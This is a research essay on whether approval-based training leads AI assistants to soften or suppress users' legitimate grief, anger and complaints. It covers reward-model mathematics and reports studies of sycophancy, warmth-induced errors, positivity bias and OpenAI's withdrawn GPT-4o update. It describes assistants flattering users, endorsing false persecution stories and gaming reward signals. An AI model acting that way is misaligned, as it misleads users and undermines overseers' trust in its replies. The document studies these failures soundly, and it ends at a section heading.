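# Wellbeing-optimizing assistants and the suppression of distress and dissent

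## The question, the terms and the argument in five steps

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that answer people in ordinary language. Their makers train them partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate pleasant, supportive replies highly. Much of the research on this practice concerns flattery. A related worry is that the same training could lead assistants to discourage grief, anger, complaint and criticism, even when the person has good reason for them.

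Suppose a nurse has just finished a night shift with twice the usual number of patients. She writes an angry message to her manager and asks an assistant to help with it. The assistant replies that her frustration makes sense and suggests she wait before sending anything. Its draft changes "you are putting patients in danger" to "I would welcome a conversation about staffing levels". She feels calmer, and either sends the milder version or sends nothing. If asked to rate the response, she probably gives it a thumbs-up. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on facts outside the conversation, such as how dangerous the ward was and how the manager would have responded to the angrier message.

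The nurse is invented, but her request is ordinary. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about two-thirds of ChatGPT writing tasks involve changing text the user supplies. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers.

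Estimates of how many people bring their troubles to assistants depend on the question asked and on who counts as a user. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support and about half use no chatbot at all. The share using them for emotional support is 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that among adults who already use generative AI, nearly a third use it for mental health support, as do almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

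### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a vast body of writing, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, an angry letter as readily as a cheerful one. They then train it on examples of good replies so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

The next stage is preference training, which adjusts the model to produce replies that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate higher. Usually, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Raters cannot read every reply, so developers use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model. It scores new replies by estimating how much raters would like them. Each round of training makes the assistant more likely to write replies that score highly.

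Suppose raters compare a warm, calming answer to the nurse with one that tells her the complaint is serious and lists the evidence she should attach. If they choose the warm answer six times in ten, the reward model will tend to score warmth a little higher. Training can then carry that small preference into millions of conversations without anyone having decided that nurses should be calmer.

Developers train assistants on several signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's written rules for the model's behaviour, and whether users like the replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers now often train on artificial examples derived from such written principles, though human feedback remains central. An assistant's soothing tone might therefore come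 mostly from a written rule rather than from raters' preferences.

### Comfort, satisfaction and wellbeing

Comfort is how good or soothed a person feels during or just after an exchange. Satisfaction is the person's judgment of the exchange, which a thumbs-up records. Wellbeing is how well the person's life goes over time, and it may include painful feelings that fit the facts.

Comfort, satisfaction and wellbeing can differ in bereavement. One widow interviewed for *Grief reaction, depression, anxiety, and coping of relatives after palliative patients’ death*, a study from Thailand, did not want people to tell her "cheer up!" and felt angry when they did. Touch helped her, and so did simply being asked whether she was OK. Another widow might take comfort in the cheerful words and be satisfied enough to thank the speaker sincerely, but still have lower wellbeing a year later if she had learned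 to keep her grief to herself.

Mourners' own accounts tend to support the first widow's view. In *Support needs, support use and perceived helpfulness of support*, a survey of people bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic, respondents valued talking about their feelings to someone who understood and accepted them. *Support needs of Australians bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic* includes platitudes and pressure to move on among the unhelpful kinds of support. Yet 71.6% of the Italian respondents in *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs* believed that moving on generally helps people more than thinking about memories of the dead. Raters who shared that belief might well prefer the reply that mourners find unhelpful, though the survey did not concern AI.

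There is experimental evidence that an assistant can appeal to users in the short term without bringing them lasting benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder towards users. They then had 2,028 UK adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They did not find the warmer versions more helpful, and the month of conversation brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, describes a milder case, an experiment in which venting to a chatbot reduced negative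 feeling but did not significantly improve stress or perceived social support.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines wellbeing by a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, and proposes that developers offer a mode trained for it. This raises the question of who judges what is good for the user. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, warns against paternalism and would leave people in control of their own conception of wellbeing. That warning also applies to an assistant that withholds consolation from a widow who asks for it, on the theory that grief will do her good, because it replaces her idea of her welfare with its maker's.

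### Which negative expression is legitimate

Legitimate negative expression is distress, anger, complaint or criticism that fits the speaker's situation and can be voiced without wronging anyone. Upsetting someone is not enough to wrong them. If a nurse writes a true account of her manager's failures, the manager may be upset to read it, but the nurse has not wronged her.

Abuse does not meet the definition. If the nurse threatens her manager or insults the manager's looks, her message wrongs its reader, however bad the ward was. But her complaint about staffing is still legitimate without the abuse. An assistant can therefore remove the abuse without suppressing anything legitimate, as long as it doesn't use the abuse as a reason to drop the complaint.

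Rumination is a harder case. Someone who goes over the same loss for the thirtieth time may have a feeling that fits the facts, and she wrongs nobody by expressing it again. Her expression is legitimate by the definition, but it may do her no good. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites research on co-rumination, in which a supportive listener helps to keep attention on the distress and can intensify it. A friend might change the subject at that point without thinking the grief improper, because the legitimacy of a feeling does not settle how a listener should respond.

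A grievance can also rest on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some in which the assistant endorsed elaborate stories of persecution, using emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED". The user's fear would be warranted if the story were true, but it isn't, so the accusation does not meet the definition even though the distress is real. Chi and colleagues distinguish telling a person that the feeling is understandable from agreeing with the person's account of what caused it. The two replies sound much alike, but an assistant can give the first without the second.

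This definition works only if someone can tell which beliefs are false, and an assistant usually has one side of the story. If Claude hears only one partner's account and agrees that the other is "definitely gaslighting" them, Anthropic counts that as sycophancy, a shift in judgement towards what the user would like to hear. Such caution is sensible with couples, but in the nurse's case it would mean answering every report of an unsafe ward with a reminder that the manager may see things differently. An investigator with access to the staffing records could use the definition to sort cases, but it gives much less guidance to a program that sees only the nurse's message.

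### Four ways of discouraging expression

If an assistant refuses to help, the nurse notices at once and can write the message herself, so she loses some time and perhaps some confidence.

The assistant can also redirect her to a breathing exercise, a counsellor or the hospital's formal reporting system. Redirection is sometimes the best help available, since a formal report may achieve more than an angry message. But it discourages expression when it directs her away from anyone who could fix the staffing.

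Softening rewords the nurse's message and removes the accusation or the demand, but she still complains. She can see the change if she compares the two drafts, though a tired person who asked for help may not look closely.

Finally, the exchange may make her stop wanting to complain. This effect is the hardest to judge because good advice can also produce it. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, one participant asked a chatbot to assess an argument he had been in. It told him he was in the wrong, and he accepted that he had to apologize. The chatbot helped him if its assessment was sound, but if it was mistaken, he gave up a fair grievance and had no reason to notice.

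### The argument

The suspicion about assistants can now take the form of five premises.

1. Preference training rewards comfort.
2. Models trained in this way therefore soften, redirect or rewrite negative expression.
3. People who use these models then express less, or act less.
4. Some of the lost expression was legitimate and valuable.
5. Ordinary feedback does not reveal the loss.

Premises 2 to 4 describe the harm. Premise 1 proposes a cause, but the harm could occur even if premise 1 is false. If written rules made assistants calming, for example, the nurse's message would be just as mild. Premise 5 explains why a well-meaning company might never correct the problem.

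The claim that training rewards comfort would be false if raters and reward models scored comforting replies no higher than equally accurate replies that leave the discomfort in place, or if other training signals cancelled the difference. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Users evidently approve of some replies that may not serve them, but this doesn't show that they prefer calming ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI also found it validating doubts and "fueling anger". An angry person may like an assistant that takes her side, in which case training on approval would make the assistant intensify her complaint.

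Premise 2 would be false if a model's replies to the same angry and grieving messages were no milder after preference training than before. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models accounts of personal conflicts, first as a stranger's story and then as the user's own. Between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical judgements disappeared when the model addressed the user directly, and for most models the gap widened when the user seemed to be in an emotional state such as sadness or loneliness. This is evidence that models hold back their own criticism of users, but it does not settle whether premise 2 is true, because a model reluctant to contradict the nurse might simply leave her anger alone.

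The third premise has the most direct evidence against it. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), replies from general-purpose models raised people's confidence that they could cope with verbal harassment, and used more action-oriented language than replies from laypeople or trained professionals. Participants in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* used chatbots to order their thoughts and draft words for difficult conversations with other people. But greater confidence or a draft may not lead to a complaint. A decisive test would randomly assign people with a current grievance to write with or without an assistant, then count what they sent and record whether they pursued the grievance. It would also have to track whom they told. Of the respondents in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) who had turned to an AI in a mental health crisis, 44% used it to vent. A nurse who vents to a chatbot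 has expressed her anger, but her manager has not heard it. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

Premise 4 is partly a value judgement, but it also depends on facts. It would be much weaker if a comparison of original and softened messages showed that softening removed only insults, errors and repetition, or if mild complaints got results as often as angry ones. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This suggests that the messages lacked something of the users' own voice, but it doesn't show that Claude had made them less angry.

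The premise about feedback fails if ratings, user complaints or small trials shift when an assistant begins to soften what people write. OpenAI's April 2025 update is mixed evidence on this. User trials looked good before the release, and the company went ahead although some expert testers felt that something was off. But it began withdrawing the update four days after the launch began, partly because of user feedback. Heavy flattery is easy to notice, but people can miss subtler behaviour even when they look for it. In the study by Chi and colleagues, lay raters caught only 60% of the cases in which clinically trained raters agreed that a model had endorsed the user's framing. A softened complaint might be even harder to catch, because the nurse rates the exchange before her manager has replied.

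## How training on approval can produce a comforting tone

Premise 1, that preference training rewards comfort, depends on what the judges of an assistant's replies prefer and on how training turns their scores into behaviour. The step from scores to behaviour is mostly mathematics, and researchers understand it well. The judges' preferences are an empirical question, and there is much less evidence about them.

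### From choices to rewards

The usual method of turning raters' choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that every reply has a hidden score, and that the wider the gap between two scores, the more reliably raters pick the higher one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training models from such comparisons, uses a formula equivalent to this one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

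P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B. The rewards of the two replies are r(A) and r(B), and exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one two points ahead wins 88%.

Developers work backwards from the choices to find the rewards that would make those choices most likely. Only the differences between rewards affect the predictions. Adding five points to every reply's reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so a reward of zero does not mean a reply is neutral or worthless.

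The assistant then trains against these rewards. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on this stage of training, describes the goal as the highest possible reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that happens to score well. The best solution to this trade-off has an exact form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

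Here y is one possible reply to a given message. The starting model writes it with probability π₀(y), and the trained model with probability π(y). The reward of the reply is r(y), and β (beta) is the weight on the penalty, so a small β lets the trained model move further from the starting model to increase reward. Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution.

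### A worked example

Suppose the starting model answers the nurse's complaint about her ward with practical help 50% of the time, a soothing reframe 30% of the time, and a reply that shares her anger 20% of the time. Raters' choices have produced rewards of 0, +1 and −1 for these replies, respectively. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in real training.

With β at 1, practical help keeps its weight of 0.5, because exp(0) is 1. The soothing reply rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815, and shared anger falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074. The weights add up to Z = 1.389, and dividing each by Z gives the new probabilities.

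| Reply | Reward | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical help | 0 | 50% | 36% | 18% |
| Soothing reframe | +1 | 30% | 59% | 81% |
| Shared anger | −1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Raters preferred the soothing reply to practical help only 73% of the time. Yet with β at 0.5, the trained assistant soothes more than four times as often as it gives practical help, although before training it gave practical help more often.

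Combining the two formulas shows why. The odds of one reply against another after training equal the odds before training, multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, it will match the raters' 73%. With a smaller β, it favors the preferred reply more strongly than the raters do. From the same even start, if six in ten raters prefer a reply (odds of 1.5 to 1), a β of 0.1 raises its odds to about 58 to 1. The other reply, which four in ten raters preferred, would then appear less than 2% of the time.

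Developers can also leave the model as it is, have it write several candidate replies and send the one with the highest reward. In the example, they send a soothing reply whenever at least one candidate is soothing, which happens 76% of the time with four candidates and 94% of the time with eight.

### When a preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) Under gentle training, any trait that a reply can have or lack becomes more common if the starting model's replies with the trait have a higher average reward than its replies without it. Under stronger training, a few replies with extreme scores can determine the outcome, so a trait can spread even if most replies with it score poorly. Training also has very little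 soothing to amplify if the starting model almost never soothes anyone.

They tested the idea on sycophancy about facts. For each question in which the user stated a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger sets of candidates made agreement more frequent on those questions and rarer on the others.

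Optimization amplifies whatever bias the reward has when scoring replies to a particular kind of message. That bias can favor correcting people, so optimization does not inherently favor pleasing them. Shapira and colleagues measured the bias for factual mistakes, and their result does not show how often a reward model scores a soothing reply to a complaint above a blunt one.

An old accident at OpenAI illustrates how far this process can go. Researchers trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text was, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever opening they gave it. The plot usually got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The sentiment scorer was probably crude and scored weddings higher than other happy events, which would make a wedding the best-scoring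 ending for any story.

The formula allows this kind of takeover. Suppose a wedding ending starts with a probability of one in ten thousand and scores one point more than everything else. With β at 0.1, training raises its probability to about 69%. The wedding stories are an anecdote without published measurements, and their reward came from an automatic sentiment score rather than from anyone's approval. They illustrate over-training well, but they aren't evidence about whether people like being cheered up.

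### Which tone people prefer

Votes are better evidence for that. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, published an analysis of tone in April 2025. The analysis used a language model to sort the replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 64% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.58, a little over half the gap between soothing and practical help in the worked example.

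When the analysts adjusted the site's rankings for tone and other features of style, expressive models such as Grok-3 dropped and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. A developer who wants to rank highly therefore has some reason to make a model more cheerful.

But the same votes count against the idea that people reward calm. The analysis defined a neutral tone as calm, factual and low in emotion, and neutral replies lost to those in every other tone except negative. The loss to very negative replies was narrow, and perhaps occurred because some visitors had asked a model to make fun of them. Voters seem to have liked emotion in a reply, especially cheerfulness. The analysis was observational, though, so the cheerful replies may just have been better answers. A vote for a cheerful answer to an everyday request is also weak evidence about what someone who is grieving would choose.

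Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, examined the tone of trained models and of the data developers train them on. They had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families play characters in 4,400 simulated group chats. The characters took turns speaking two or three sentences at a time on topics such as whether national security requires government surveillance. For comparison, the researchers used two large collections of conversations between paid online workers. They scored every utterance with VADER, a standard tool for measuring how positive or negative a text is.

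The simulated chats were more positive than the human ones for every model except OpenAI's o3, which showed no significant difference from people on one of the two collections. o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, both built to reason through a problem before answering, were less positive than the other models. The simulated characters also used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did. With one of the Llama models, chats became more positive as the group grew beyond five participants, up to the largest group of 32. Bian and colleagues suggest that each character was answering remarks that were already agreeable.

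Bian and colleagues then examined two collections of scored replies, PRISM and UltraFeedback. People scored the replies in PRISM from 0 to 100, while an AI model scored those in UltraFeedback from 0 to 10. Bian and colleagues called a reply preferred if it scored above the midpoint of the scale and rejected if it scored below. In both collections, the preferred replies were more positive on average than the rejected ones. The gap was wider in PRISM, which might mean that people favour a positive tone more than an AI judge does, though the collections also differ in other ways.

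If Premise 1 is true, the data and the models should lean the same way, and they do. But Bian and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. They did not train a model on either collection, or compare one model before and after preference training. Models show some positivity before that stage, and some kinds of later training reduce it. The researchers also split the replies without pairing two replies to the same message, so the gap could have arisen because cheerful messages drew replies that were both cheerful and highly scored, even if no rater ever chose a cheerful reply over a sober one.

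Sentiment scores are too coarse for this subject in any case. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that a measured therapeutic reply and one that instantly validates the person may both score as positive. The same might be true of a reply that congratulates the nurse on standing up for her patients and urges her to send the angry message tonight.

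Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest that strain might make raters favour emotional support more than they otherwise would. Raters are often contract workers, and some may also label harmful material. If this work wears them down, their choices could drift towards replies that acknowledge feelings early and validate them strongly. Developers rely on averaging to cancel out raters' individual quirks, but averaging cannot remove a drift that many raters share. In a hypothetical case, rested raters have no preference between a soothing and a practical reply, while strained raters pick the soothing one 88% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the soothing reply wins 69% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.8 points higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk want others to test their hypothesis. Most of the public evidence of strain concerns content moderators, and much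 less concerns people who rank replies.

### What else changes when a model becomes warmer

A comforting tone might matter little if it didn't change what the assistant said. A warm assistant could tell the nurse everything a cold one would, and she would find it more pleasant to hear.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a model's style can be changed without changing the substance of its replies. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in them to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation, instructing it to preserve the meaning and facts. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

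On questions with checkable answers, the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm models were wrong more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical knowledge. When the user stated a mistaken belief along with the question, the gap was 11 points. In one example, a user mentions feeling down and says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

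The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Anger and happiness did not significantly widen it. Li and colleagues studied models with no extra training in warmth and likewise found that loneliness and distress brought the largest shifts away from criticism.

Retraining alone did not cause the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Except for one of the smaller models, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably not have noticed the damage.

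The models in this experiment learned by imitating examples, not from raters' choices, so the experiment cannot show that approval makes models warm. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they did not test this. They did show that a developer who makes a model warmer, for whatever reason, may also make it less willing to contradict people.

A warm model could either support or weaken a person's grievance. If the nurse writes that the ward is dangerous, the model may be quick to agree. But if she writes sadly that a missed dose was probably her own fault, when she had twice the usual number of patients, a model that tends to go along with sad people's mistakes may agree with that too, leaving her with nothing to complain about. The experiment used factual questions rather than cases like hers, although Ibrahim and colleagues report early signs of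 the same tendency in personal advice.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the closest thing to a public test of using approval as a reward. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

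OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

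A small shift in the weight given to user feedback can reverse the direction of training, even if users' tastes stay the same. For example, the primary signal might score practical help half a point above a soothing reply, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the soothing reply one point higher. If the ratings count a quarter as much as the primary signal, practical help leads by a quarter of a point, and training makes soothing replies rarer. If they count equally, the soothing reply leads by half a point, and training makes soothing replies more common.

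OpenAI's checks were poorly suited to catching the problem. None of its standard pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its trial with a small group of users measured reactions to the new model partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the model had just been trained on. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings can be expected to do well in such a trial, whether or not it serves people better.

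The episode's strength as evidence for premise 1 is that it involved a real product, real users and a reward that came directly from their approval. Its weakness is that several things changed at once, and OpenAI has not published a comparison in which only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data varied. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

The updated model's behaviour also fits the premise poorly, because it fuelled anger as well as flattering people. OpenAI found that it urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions too. Whether training on approval makes a model calm people or stir them up may depend on who rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote a message also rates the replies, because that person may share the mistake in it. The same might be true of anger. A hired rater who reads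 the nurse's message may well like the calm, sensible reply, while the nurse herself prefers one that takes her side.

In the worked example, her ratings might give shared anger a reward of +1 and the other two replies 0. Shared anger would then rise from 20% to 40% with β at 1, and to 65% with β at 0.5. Existing evidence makes it likely that approval favours agreeable and positive replies, but it gives much weaker support to the narrower claim that approval favours replies that calm angry people.

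### What a wellbeing objective would have to measure

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would probably discourage flattery that people tire of. But a widow could be satisfied for years with an assistant that gently changed the subject whenever she mentioned her husband. To train for her wellbeing, a developer would have to measure how her life was going.

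Measuring how a reply affects someone's life is much harder than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The formula needs a reward for each reply, but the effects may take months to appear and are mixed up with everything else that happens to the person, including hundreds of other replies. The developer would also need to estimate how the person would have fared with a different reply. The most reliable way to do this is to assign people at random to different versions of an assistant and follow them, as Kirk and colleagues did with their warmer and colder models, though their study lasted four weeks, which is short compared with the length of a bereavement.

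The developer would still have to decide what to measure, and the choice would change how the assistant treats grief. One option is momentary mood, which researchers can measure by asking people several times a day how they feel. Every hour of grief would then lower the score. If the score covers only the next hour, the best reply to the widow is the one that most improves her mood in that time, perhaps a distraction or a consoling thought, and the assistant is again maximizing comfort. A score that adds up her moods over a year can favor a painful conversation tonight, but only if the conversation prevents more pain than it causes.

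Life satisfaction is a person's own judgement of her life as a whole, often given as a number from 0 to 10. A widow can cry every evening and still think she has had a good life. Another may answer 3 for two years because her husband is dead, whatever any assistant writes to her. The developer would have to compare her with similar widows to avoid blaming the assistant for her low score. An assistant could also raise the number without improving the person's life, by encouraging her to expect less or reminding her of her blessings shortly before the survey. A nurse who had learned to be content with a dangerous ward would score higher too.

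The proposal by Anderson and colleagues for a wellbeing mode focuses on longer-term functioning and life outcomes. Functioning might include whether the widow sleeps and eats, does her job, looks after her children and sees her friends. Grief would count against her only if it interfered with these things, so the assistant would have no reason to try to stop her crying. But the result depends on which activities the developer counts and when it measures them. If the measure is mostly about work, a widow who returns to her job within a week and tells nobody how she feels would seem to be functioning better than one who spends a long time mourning with her family, though a check after two years might reverse that ranking.

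Measuring the nurse's wellbeing over a longer period would not solve the problem her complaint raises. If she sends the angry message, she may face a hostile manager, lose sleep and perhaps lose her job, and any of these wellbeing measures could detect the harm to her. Her patients are the most likely to benefit, but her wellbeing score does not include their safety. An assistant trained only on its users' wellbeing could therefore learn to talk her out of a complaint she ought to make, and its measurements might show that this was good for her.

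## Which way trained models lean: cheerful, subdued or evasive

Premise 2 is that preference training makes models soften, redirect or rewrite negative expression. Some people who suspect this find assistants relentlessly upbeat, while others find them bland, flattering or unwilling to commit themselves. These faults would affect the nurse's complaint differently, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

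Positivity bias is a tendency to be more positive, in content or tone, than the facts or the user's own words warrant. An assistant with this bias might tell the nurse that her terrible night is a chance to build a stronger team. Dampening is a tendency to avoid intense emotion, whether positive or negative. A dampening assistant would call the night "challenging" and, a week later, call her promotion "a welcome development". A sycophantic assistant would agree that the manager is negligent because the nurse obviously thinks so. An evasive assistant avoids disagreement by giving no judgement. It might say that staffing is a complex issue and ask the nurse how she is sleeping.

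Psychologists sort feelings by valence, which is how pleasant they are, and arousal, which is how intense they are. Fury and elation have opposite valence, but both are high in arousal. Positivity bias raises valence and dampening lowers arousal, so researchers can distinguish them by checking whether an assistant responds to good news with celebration or restraint. Sycophancy and evasion concern judgement more than tone. To detect them, a researcher has to know what the model would have written if the user had no stake in the answer. A researcher couldn't tell from a single mild reply to an angry nurse whether it came from positivity bias, dampening or evasion.

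### Positive by default

Book reviews provide the clearest evidence of positivity bias. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) took ten human reviews of each of 742 books from the reader-review site Goodreads. They asked five models to write up to ten reviews of each book from its title alone. A sentiment classifier marked each review as praise (1) or criticism (0), and they averaged the marks for each book. With ten reviews, an average above 0.95 means all ten were positive.

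| Who wrote the reviews | Books with an average above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, with no assistant training | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama-2 trained on example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, which also had preference training | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The three Llama models started from the same base, so they allow a before-and-after comparison that Bian and colleagues did not make. Before any assistant training, Llama-2 reviewed books almost as critically as people do, and nearly all of the positivity came later.

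It is harder to say how much of it came from preference training. Vicuna had none, yet its share rose from 5.9% to 44.7%, so a model can become much more positive just by imitating examples. Those examples were conversations with ChatGPT, which had itself been through preference training. Llama-2-chat's higher share, 82.1%, is consistent with raters' choices adding to the effect, but Llama-2-chat also learned from different examples.

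The lean was hard to remove. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama-2-chat to write as a particular named person, the share fell to 58.1%, still about twenty times the human figure. The same instruction lowered GPT-4's share only to 97.6%. Making the models choose their words more randomly helped a little, but at the most random setting about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were too garbled to use.

These models are now old, and the task didn't specify an opinion of the book. If a user had said she hated it, the models would presumably have written a different review. The study therefore measures what models write when the prompt doesn't say which sentiment to express, whereas the nurse already has a feeling when she starts the conversation.

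*Lost Before Translation* (2026) comes closer to her case because it starts with texts that already carry a strong emotion and passes them repeatedly between AI systems. After 100 steps, the texts had become more hopeful whatever emotion they started with. Angry texts stayed mainly angry, though their hope score rose from 0.02 to 1.51. In texts that began with disgust, the disgust score fell from 5.0 to 1.57, and hope became the strongest emotion. A complaint goes through far fewer than 100 steps, so the direction of the change matters more than its size. Positivity bias may leave the anger in a letter but add a hopeful ending.

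### Two tests that measure something else

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, appears to test the suspicion directly. He put 52 questions to GPT-4 in a neutral, a positive and a negative tone, and concluded that the model "rebounds" from a user's negativity into a comfort mode. If that were right, it would strongly support premise 2.

The design cannot support the conclusion. One question, in its neutral version, was whether coffee improves concentration. In the positive version the user called it obvious that coffee does, and in the negative version the user called the claim dubious. Both versions express a belief about coffee more than an emotion. GPT-4 then rated its own answers, using instructions that defined "positive" as taking an affirmative position on the question. So if a sceptical user asked whether coffee helps and GPT-4 answered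 that it does, the answer could count as an emotional rebound.

The figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, 14 of the 52 negatively worded questions (27%) drew negative answers, but the table gives 11.5%. For neutral questions that drew positive answers, the text gives 49% and the table gives 15.4%. Bardol also reports that tone made almost no difference on sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, but in his table for those topics, negatively worded questions drew negative answers 67% of the time and positively worded ones never did. At most, the study gives a rough idea of how often GPT-4 agreed with a leading question.

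*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student facing an exam, and asked separately for the probabilities of success and failure, which should add up to 100%. It subtracts 100 from the sum and treats a positive score as optimism, although a higher estimate of failure also raises the score. Fourteen models scored above zero, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below it.

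The score measures how far a model overstates the probability of whichever outcome the question names. That is a real flaw, but it has nothing to do with optimism. Swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged, so a model that puts success at 70% and failure at 40% scores +10, and so does a model that puts success at 40% and failure at 70%.

Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their trained versions and found that post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, raised the score in all four Llama pairs and lowered it in all five Qwen pairs. Different companies' training can move the same score in opposite directions, so a result from one family of models may not hold for another.

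### Positivity before preference training

Some of the lean may predate preference training. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models in separate prompts how it would feel to win or lose various sums between 20p and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Eight of the nine models with assistant training rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people doing this task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom.

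The tenth model, a base model called Llama-3.1-405b, leaned the same way, with a fitted intensity of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. Marks and Vollberg suggest that it may have absorbed the lean from ordinary writing, where positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. They treat the result as preliminary. It comes from an earlier round with slightly different prompts, the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test, and the lean appeared in only 62% of the simulated participants.

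If the result holds, preference training cannot be the only cause of positivity. It could still make the lean large by amplifying a tendency the base model already had. That would also fit the book reviews, where the base model was only slightly more positive than people and the trained models were much more positive.

The money results depend heavily on how the researcher asks, though. When two of the models rated all the sums together in a single prompt, the lean disappeared in one and reversed in the other. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would talk with a widow.

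### Dampening inside Claude

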